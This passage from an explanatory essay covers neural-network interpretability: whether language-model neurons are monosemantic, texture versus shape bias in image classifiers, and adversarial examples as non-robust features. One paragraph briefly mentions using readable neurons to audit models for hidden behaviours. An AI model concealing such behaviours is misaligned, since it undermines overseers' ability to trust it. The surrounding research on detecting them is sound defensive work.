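Cammarata also withdraws the original evidence. *Zoom In* had described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. The team supposed that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit like it. He thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review. A V shape would explain the neuron's response to cat faces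 and car bonnets better than its response to cat legs.

The retraining result is striking, but "easily interpretable" is largely his own judgment. Colin and colleagues' task would be a good independent check. ResNet50 is also a reason for caution. Its designers also wanted to make deep networks easier to train, but its features lined up with neurons less well than the older VGG16's did.

### One neuron, two poles

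Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. He treats the two signs as separate poles that can have different jobs. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

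The figures he cites from 2023 are far lower. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studied a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. OpenAI's automated description project, which Cammarata had started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models, tools and standards have all changed since, so the rise to 90% can't be attributed to cleaner networks alone. Cammarata attributes it to both better tools and modern models.

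He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones during training, each growing out of an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so the first and last patterns would look unrelated to someone who hadn't seen the middle stage.

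Cammarata traces the idea to a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), an OpenAI study of CLIP that he worked on. The study is best known for a neuron that responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. These look nothing alike, but anyone who knows the character can see the connection.

Recursive generalisation makes a neuron's behaviour explainable, but what the neuron represents need not be a human concept. People know what "diy" means and can see how it leads to "do it yourself", but nobody has a category that contains both the letters "iy" and home repairs. The mismatch is mild, and a researcher who knows how the neuron developed can understand it.

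### Strong activations and fixed outputs

In November, Cammarata's colleagues supplied more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses a few groups of neurons, called experts, to process each token (a word or piece of a word). When they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

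Tigges and colleagues then traced which parts of the network drive each neuron and which parts use its output, and grouped each neuron's activity into "modes" with a common function. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the others. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Researchers had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching a neuron off. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

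Passing the last test is the most impressive, because a description that only fitted old examples would probably fail it. The first test is much easier. Random text is rarely about Colorado, so even an overly broad description such as "American places" would do well.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at the other end of the neuron. Their study, published by Anthropic, asks what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. The layers of a language model communicate through the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. A neuron with activation $a$ changes this list $r$ by

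$$r \rightarrow r + a\,w$$

where $w$ is a vector that training has fixed for that neuron. The neuron can add more or less of $w$, or subtract it, but it cannot write anything else.

Their example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds the name "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention John.

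Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. These results suggest that some apparently mixed neurons do one simple thing in many contexts.

### What counts as one job

The 90% and 1% figures measure different things. Cammarata's figure describes what each pole does across many texts, while Shone and Dunlap's describes what a neuron adds at one moment. A neuron that activates for twenty unrelated reasons can still have a single output, which makes its effect easy to read, but predicting when that effect will occur requires knowing all twenty reasons.

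Counting by pole also makes a layer look less mixed. In the worked example with the cat, the car and the trumpet, the second neuron is positive only for cars and negative only for trumpets. The first neuron's positive pole also responds to one thing, but its negative pole responds to two. Three of the four poles therefore respond to only one thing, even though the layer was built to be in superposition. Larger networks may behave differently, but a high share of such poles does not by itself rule out superposition.

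Counting weaker activations also raises the number of related things per neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one for the *Titanic* that responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. When he looks more closely at strong activations only, about 97% of what he examines is free of arbitrary mixtures, though the samples are small. He doesn't think a single score is very important, but included a rough number because early readers felt lost without one.

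Tigges and colleagues defend focusing on strong activations because they found that weak ones contribute little to the loss. But Bushnaq's 2024 warning about autoencoders also applies here. A small rise in loss can hide the absence of many features, because most features are rarely needed. A 2.9% rise averaged over ordinary text could include a complete failure on something unusual.

The 92.2% figure also depends on which neurons the team counted. Their model has one expert that is always on, which they left untouched. In a reply based on measurements of 23 models, inneratom-ai reported that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule when that expert is included, compared with 7.8% without it. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same rise in loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent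 selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. inneratom-ai left that check on the Goodfire model, and a direct test of the 90% claim, for later work.

The choice of test text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the writer testingthewaters calls for tests on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Familiar descriptions are most likely to work on ordinary text. A neuron that seems to be about Colorado there might do something quite different on a string of random words.

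### From one neuron to the whole network

Even if every neuron had a short and accurate description, there would be a great many to combine. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
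| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models are sparser in that they need a smaller share of their neurons (the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3), but the number needed rises in every family. Nobody can follow 286,000 labelled parts for each word, and a list of labels doesn't explain how the parts interact. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, which makes the fact readable, but a researcher still has to work out how they produce the answer together.

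Superposition may exist elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons the Goodfire team studied. The residual stream is the list of numbers those neurons read from and write to, and the need for compression is much greater there. One reason she doesn't expect superposition in the neurons is that the interference in the worked example would create too much noise if it occurred everywhere. On this view, the neurons could be as clean as Cammarata believes even if the residual stream has something like superposition.

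Other researchers received his essay with both enthusiasm and doubt. In the news summary of the interview, Chris Potts of Stanford calls it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Cammarata agrees that it is not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

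Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team described its turn to more practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), from decomposing models completely towards catching and explaining misbehaviour in current ones. Readable neurons can help with this narrower work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

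## Texture, shape and what image classifiers rely on

An image classifier could use fur, whiskers, ears or outline to identify a cat in a photograph. Experiments since 2025 have considerably weakened the view, which prevailed for several years, that convolutional networks mainly use the fur. If they did, a network's concept of a cat would differ from a person's even when both gave the same answer, as with Freiesleben's sweater classifier, which relies on the knit.

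### Why small patches are often enough

A neuron in the first layer of a convolutional network sees only a few pixels. Later neurons combine the outputs of neighbouring ones, so the region they see grows, and near the end it can cover most of the image. ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier that appears in most of these experiments, then averages its last activations over a grid of 7 by 7 positions. Its score for class $c$ is

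$$s_c = b_c + \frac{1}{49} \sum_{p=1}^{49} w_c \cdot a_p$$

where $a_p$ is the list of activations at position $p$, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and bias for the class. If fur is visible at 30 positions, it adds to the score for "cat" 30 times, while an ear at one position adds to it once. Swapping the 49 positions around changes nothing. The arrangement of a cat's parts can therefore affect the score only if earlier layers have already combined distant parts into a single activation, and the network has to learn to do that. A fur detector needs only a few layers, and once a network can identify most cats by their fur, learning the outline as well does little to lower its error.

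ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes on which most of these networks were trained, can largely be solved using only small local patterns. Brendel and Bethge showed this with BagNets, modified ResNet-50s whose neurons each receive input from only a small square of the image. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that a BagNet limited to squares of 33 by 33 pixels had the right class among its five best guesses for 86.4% of images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, about a six-hundredth of the image, the figure was still 70.0%. A BagNet can use only local patterns, but an ordinary network could also use larger structures, so a different test is needed to find out whether it does.

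### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 images of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles, from 16 everyday categories. They merged pairs of these into 1,280 images using style transfer, an algorithm that adjusts an image until a network's activations match the layout of one picture and the surface statistics of another.

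People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

The formula excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. ResNet-50's top answer for the image of a cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant".

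Simpler tests had also suggested that the networks relied on texture, because they did much worse than people on black silhouettes and on drawings made only of edges. But those pictures look very different from ImageNet photographs, so the networks may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. The cue-conflict images were meant to avoid this problem by staying closer to natural photographs.

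### Training on restyled photographs

The bias could come from the architecture or from the training data. To separate the two, the team replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of one of 79,434 paintings, chosen at random. This mostly preserved the outline, but the texture no longer predicted the class. When the team trained and tested the 9-pixel BagNet on these images, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained and tested the same way reached 79.0%, and its shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose from 22% to 81%.

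A ResNet-50 trained only on restyled images classified 60.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of image and finishing on ordinary ones raised accuracy to 76.7% and also made the network better at locating objects in another dataset. The network trained only on restyled images coped better than the standard one with noise, changes of contrast and every other distortion the team tried except blur.

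Much gentler changes to the training images also make networks rely more on shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced a large part of the texture bias to data augmentation, the random alterations engineers make to training images to add variety. In standard training, the network sees random crops, and a small crop of a cat may show fur but no outline. With less severe cropping, plus random blur, noise and colour changes, networks classified most of the conflicting images by shape.

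Hermann and colleagues also found that networks learn shape at least as easily as texture from a dataset in which the two conflict, so convolution doesn't make shape especially hard to learn, although it does make texture easy. They could even recover shape information from the hidden layers of networks that classified images by texture. Those networks represented shape, but it had little effect on their answers. An answer that seems alien is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the feature a person would use.

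### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raised three objections to the original experiment. First, the texture images contained more than texture. A picture that merges the shape of a boat with the "texture" of chairs keeps pieces of chair contour, and a network that classifies it as a chair may be responding to those. Second, style transfer covered the background as well as the object, so a network that averages over positions, as ResNet-50 does, gets evidence for the texture class from the whole image but evidence for the shape class from only part of it. Third, the icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged anyone who was unsure towards shape.

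They also make the more basic complaint that a conflict between two cues shows which one wins, but not how badly the network would do without the winning cue. A cue may win only because it is more conspicuous in that particular picture.

So they took 800 ordinary photographs and weakened one cue at a time. Cutting an image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles breaks up its global shape. A 6 by 6 grid breaks up local shape too, such as a face or a wheel. A filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges reduces texture, and converting to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people saw each photograph in only one version and chose from written names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what each achieved on the unaltered photographs:

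| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

A network that recognised objects mainly by texture should have lost the most accuracy when texture was removed. The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and only 28% without local shape. Newer training, with stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, raised the 28% to 62% on the same architecture. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people. EfficientNet, though also recent, has not closed the gap with people.

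The 80% and 28% figures are not quite comparable, because the two alterations differ in strength. By the team's measurements, the smoothing filter leaves about half of an image's texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of its shape. The network might have lost more than a fifth of its accuracy if the filter had removed all of the texture.

The shuffle on its own is better evidence. Texture is a repeating pattern, so it survives inside the tiles, and the measurements confirm that shuffling leaves it intact. Yet the standard ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy on the shuffled images. This is surprising because the BagNets did well using squares about the same size as these tiles. The most likely explanation is that a network can learn to classify images from small patches when it has nothing larger to use, but an ordinary ResNet-50 learns to use larger pieces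 and depends on them.

Some of the damage may come from the straight edges between tiles, which natural photographs don't have. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that some modern augmentations resemble their alterations (one blanks out blocks of the image), so a newer network may have been trained on similar images. That training, rather than more human-like vision, could explain part of the rise from 28% to 62%.

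It also isn't obvious that a network should do well on shuffled images to count as using shape. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a smaller ResNet partly to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so picks up mostly edges. The new network's results on the cue-conflict test were much closer to people's. Its accuracy on shuffled images fell more steeply than an ordinary network's, as we would expect if it had come to depend on shape. People strongly prefer shape but can often recognise objects without it. Citing the 2025 critique, Kihara and colleagues treat the cue-conflict result alone as showing only a shift in preference. They base their conclusion that the network depends less on fine texture on further tests, such as its robustness to fine-grained noise and JPEG compression.

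### A ratio that hides how much a network recognises

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticised the shape-bias formula itself in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Suppose one network gives the shape answer for 8% of images and the texture answer for 2%, and another gives them for 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 0.8, even though the first network recognises the shape or texture in only 10% of images.

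This is close to what happens in practice. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average network named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. About three quarters of the answers matched neither, and the formula leaves them out. The usual procedure hides this by considering only a short list of classes. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, but only "cat" is on the list, its answer is recorded as "cat".

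Many of the images are also hard for people. A keyboard in elephant skin, for example, looks like elephant skin and very little like a keyboard. In a study with 88 participants, agreement about the textures was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the shapes. People in the original experiment may therefore sometimes have chosen shape because they couldn't make out the texture.

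The replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images. Half come from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and half from ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The team stripped each image down to the relevant cue. For each cue, the score is the mean reciprocal rank of the right class among all the network's guesses:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

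If the right class ranks first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of texture and shape sensitivity, so this ratio can still be reported, along with the two sensitivities used to calculate it.

ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test but has 0.49 on the new one, which amounts to no preference. The new test also reverses some conclusions about training. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered within a small limit to make it fail, had seemed to produce a strong shape bias. On the new test, it has no significant effect on preference and does not make networks better at using either shape or texture.

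The ratio is most clearly misleading for quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. As the team reduced the number of digits, accuracy fell but the old shape bias rose, which would suggest that the networks were starting to see more like people. On the new test, sensitivity to both shape and texture fell.

The new test also has weaknesses, though they don't affect the objections to the old formula. It uses different objects for its shape classes and its texture classes, so it measures how well a network recognises an hourglass by shape and a strawberry by texture, but not which cue the network would use for a cat, which has both. The figure of 0.49 must also depend on which twenty classes the team picked. And the team validated the test partly by checking that each training method had the effect they expected, so a test that gave a surprising but correct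 answer would do worse on that check.

### When texture is the right thing to use

The networks discussed so far all classify everyday photographs. Burgert and colleagues repeated their suppression tests with ResNet-50s trained from scratch on five medical and five satellite image datasets. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant the accuracy on unaltered images.

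On satellite images, reducing texture hurt performance substantially in all five collections, as did removing colour, while breaking up shape mattered less than it does for everyday photographs. The classes include fields and residential areas, which have characteristic surfaces but no fixed outline. Medical networks relied more on colour, although the collections varied a good deal. Reducing texture hurt performance moderately on microscope images of tissue and blood cells and hardly at all on images of skin and retinas. Colour played no part for chest X-rays, which are already grey.

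The satellite network's reliance on texture hardly seems alien, since a person looking at the same picture would also identify a ploughed field by its surface. The medical results suggest that shape bias is not always desirable, because the colour of a skin lesion or a stained tissue sample can be part of the diagnosis. A network that ignored colour in favour of outlines might score higher on a test of human likeness but make less accurate diagnoses.

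### Texture in the visual brain

Even for everyday objects, people's brains respond to texture far more than their answers suggest. For *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people as they watched a rapid stream of pictures. Each of 200 photographs appeared in three versions: the original, one with the background removed, and a texture version that kept the local patterns but scrambled the object beyond recognition.

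For every pair of pictures, the researchers measured how different the brain's responses were and how different the activations were in each of five networks. They then tested, on people and pictures they had held back, how well the differences in activations predicted the differences in brain responses. The predictions were best when people were looking at the texture versions. When people looked at the original photographs, a network's activations for the originals predicted their brain responses only marginally better than its activations for the texture versions did. Many researchers had taken networks' known ability to predict brain activity as a sign that brains and networks recognise objects in the same way. Loke and colleagues attribute most of that ability to a shared sensitivity to texture.

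*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) draws the same conclusion about human visual processing. It starts from the puzzle that making networks better at recognising objects does not reliably make them better at predicting neural responses. A texture-based match between networks and the brain would explain this, because a network could improve by learning more about whole objects without getting better at predicting the brain's response to texture.

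Recordings from individual brain cells are consistent with this. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports a bias towards texture in macaques, in a region important for recognising objects. In *Neuronal Tuning Aligns Dynamically with Object- and Texture Manifolds*, researchers used the responses of cells in the visual cortex to guide two image generators, one that emphasised texture and one that emphasised whole objects, towards the images that excited the cells most. In one of the higher visual areas, many cells responded equally well to both generators' images. These cells seemed to respond to small motifs that both kinds of image contained.

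If human and animal brains also encode texture, it is a poor candidate for an alien representation. But the scalp recordings call for caution, because people watched passively, at a tenth of a second per picture, and did not have to recognise anything. The texture versions also came from an algorithm built on VGG-19, another image classifier, so they may preserve the patterns that such networks represent best.

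Networks and people can both use texture and still differ in which textures they treat as the same. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) found that the convolutional networks that best model the visual system do not have more human-like representations of texture. A companion study, *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026), found that vision transformers predict human texture recognition better than a convolutional network does.

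### What is left of the claim

Older networks tend to classify images by texture when shape and texture conflict, and some vision scientists still regard this as a basic difference from people. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports that misleading texture harms recognition considerably more in networks than in people. This is consistent with the suppression results, because a network can recognize objects fairly well when texture is faint and still misclassify them when the texture is vivid and belongs to something else.

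There is better evidence for a difference in how networks use the arrangement of parts, and this difference varies from one network to another. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, built pairs of pictures by arranging the same 16 square patches in two ways, for example to form a wolf and an elephant. A network that only added up evidence from separate patches would give both pictures the same answer, so a network must use the arrangement to get both right. Results ranged widely across 86 networks, and transformers trained on unlabelled images, or on images paired with text, did best.

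"Networks see textures where people see objects" is roughly true of how networks from the 2010s classified one unusual kind of picture. It poorly describes what those networks need to classify ordinary photographs, and it is even less accurate for the best networks since. The claim was never good evidence of alien concepts, because elephant skin and the sweater's knit are both familiar to people, whose brains respond to texture even when they answer "cat". Networks and people differ in how much weight they give each cue. Evidence of alien concepts has to come from networks' use of patterns that people cannot see at all.

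## Patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see

Adversarial examples are the best-known evidence that networks use patterns people cannot see. They are inputs altered slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer but people notice no difference, such as the panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon. An attacker makes such an image by changing the pixels to raise the network's error, much as training changes the weights to lower it. The attacker keeps the total change below a limit $\epsilon$ so that people would not notice it.

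An image made to fool one network often fools others too, even ones with a different architecture and different training images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) points out that the other networks often give the same wrong label. This counts against researchers' first explanation of these failures, which was that they were noise, caused by the network memorising accidental quirks of its training images. Networks that had memorised different quirks shouldn't make the same mistakes.

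Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. Networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, and an adversarial attack changes them so that they predict a different label.

### Ten thousand weak clues

An artificial task shows how a clue can be both reliable and easy to reverse. It is a variant of a task that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues introduced in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) contain a full description of the original task.

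Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The input contains 10,000 measurements, each equal to $0.03y$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement is almost useless, because its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. When all the measurements are added, the signal grows to $300y$, while the noise partly cancels and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. The sum has the wrong sign only when the noise is more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so its sign matches the label for about 99.9% of inputs.

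Now an attacker shifts every measurement by 0.06 against the label. The shift is tiny compared with the noise in any one measurement, but it changes the average measurement to $-0.03y$ and the sum to around $-300y$, so the same classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time.

Suppose the input also contains one strong clue, which equals $y$ in 90% of cases and $-y$ in the rest. A shift of 0.06 cannot change the clue's sign.

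| Classifier uses | Correct normally | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 10,000 weak clues | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong clue alone | 90% | 90% |

Ordinary training rewards only the results in the middle column, so it favours the sum.

Ilyas and colleagues' definitions make this precise. For them a feature $f$ is any function that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

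$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst alteration $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. In the example, the attack changes the rescaled sum's correlation with the label from 0.95 to −0.95, and the strong clue's from 0.80 to 0.74. The definitions depend on human perception only through $\Delta$, which researchers restrict to changes too small for people to notice.

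### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on labelled photographs.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
3. Alter the image imperceptibly until the classifier labels it "cat".
4. Give the altered image the label "cat", and treat all the other training images the same way.
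5. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like a collection of labelling mistakes. If the alterations were only glitches in the first network, the second would learn nothing from them about real cats. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was far above the 10% or so expected from guessing:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Restricted ImageNet (9 classes) |
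|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gave the lowest accuracy but is the most convincing version. With random classes, altering a dog image toward "cat" might add faint visible traces of a cat, and Gabriel Goh showed that a network can get a small amount of accuracy from such traces. Under the fixed rule, every dog is labeled "cat", so a network that relied on visible shape would learn to call real dogs cats and get nearly every test image wrong. The network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible alterations, even though visible shape was an easier but misleading clue.

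The team also trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images, which suggests that attacks transfer between networks because the networks have learned similar non-robust features.

Some adversarial examples do not work this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed ones that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. So although the relabelling experiment shows that networks use predictive patterns people cannot see, it does not show what share of adversarial examples depends on those patterns.

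Ilyas and colleagues also argued that ears and tails have no special status for a classifier if an invisible pattern predicts the label equally well. As long as a network relies on such patterns, an explanation that mentions only things people recognise will leave out part of what the network does. Better interpretability tools cannot solve this, so they concluded that training has to incorporate human preferences.

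### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training does this by changing what the network has to minimise:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights and biases and $L$ for its error. In each round, the training program searches for the small change to each image that raises the error most, then adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the right label. In the example with 10,000 weak clues, the sum would now give the wrong answer almost every time, so training would favour the strong clue.

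In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared the last hidden layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 with that of an adversarially trained one. They could alter a photograph almost invisibly until its activations in the ordinary network nearly matched those of a completely different photograph. In the adversarially trained network, they could match the activations only by making the first photograph look like the second.

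They also generated images that activate a single neuron as strongly as possible. For ordinary networks, these images were mostly patterns that nobody could make sense of. For adversarially trained networks, the images were recognisable, and raising one neuron's activation could add stripes to a photograph. Researchers usually have to constrain such images to look natural, which makes it hard to know how much of the picture comes from the network rather than the constraint. These images were recognisable without any such constraint, so the improvement came from the network.

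However, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 57.9%. It raised accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 35.2%.

Adversarial training still lowers accuracy, though by less than it once did. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, they were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, the average gap was 17.5 points, though many of those comparisons used related rather than identical architectures. The ten most robust ImageNet networks averaged 77.9% on normal photographs, better than Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 but 13 points behind the best ordinary classifier. The networks date from 2024 or earlier.

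Extra robustness still seems to reduce accuracy on normal images. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that when a leading method used stronger attacks during training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on normal images fell from 82.1% to 78.8%, while accuracy under a standard set of attacks rose only from 50.7% to 51.1%.

We would expect some loss of accuracy if adversarial training removes features that predict the label, but this loss isn't mathematically necessary. Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial data on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, though ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile solution instead.

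### Images that only one network recognises

Researchers can also compare networks with people by examining which images each treats as equivalent. In colour vision research, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created metamers for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started with random noise and adjusted it until the activations in a chosen layer nearly matched those for a natural photograph. Later layers receive only those activations, so they also respond as they would to the photograph, and the network gives the same label.

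People then sorted the images into 16 categories. They should still have been able to name the object if the network had discarded only details that don't matter to people. For all ten standard image classifiers in the main experiments, people's accuracy fell from layer to layer and was near chance by the last layers, where many of the images looked like noise. Networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results, as did image networks trained without labels. Training on Geirhos and colleagues' restyled photographs, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognise.

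Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, unlike training with random alterations of the same size, but late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Robustness itself doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, yet people recognised the metamers of one far better.

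Metamers mainly show what a network ignores. For example, the image lacks everything a person would need to see an elephant, but this does not affect the network's response. Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers too, and those they did recognise tended to be recognisable to people. Much of the mismatch is therefore specific to each network, unlike the non-robust features in the relabelling experiment, which several architectures could learn. Individual people may have similar quirks, but nobody can yet test this by making metamers for a particular brain.

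In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarially trained networks sort images as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two such networks labelled differently. For example, one network might label a picture "lion" with high confidence while the other labelled it "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each network matched their choices 49–51% of the time, whereas the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85–87% of the time.

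The chance-level result is less bad than it sounds, because the two networks always disagree, so exactly one of them matches any given answer and their average has to be 50%. A network that classified the pictures as people do could still have scored far above the others, but none did. Better evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81% of the time. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training directly controls a network's answers only for images very close to real photographs.

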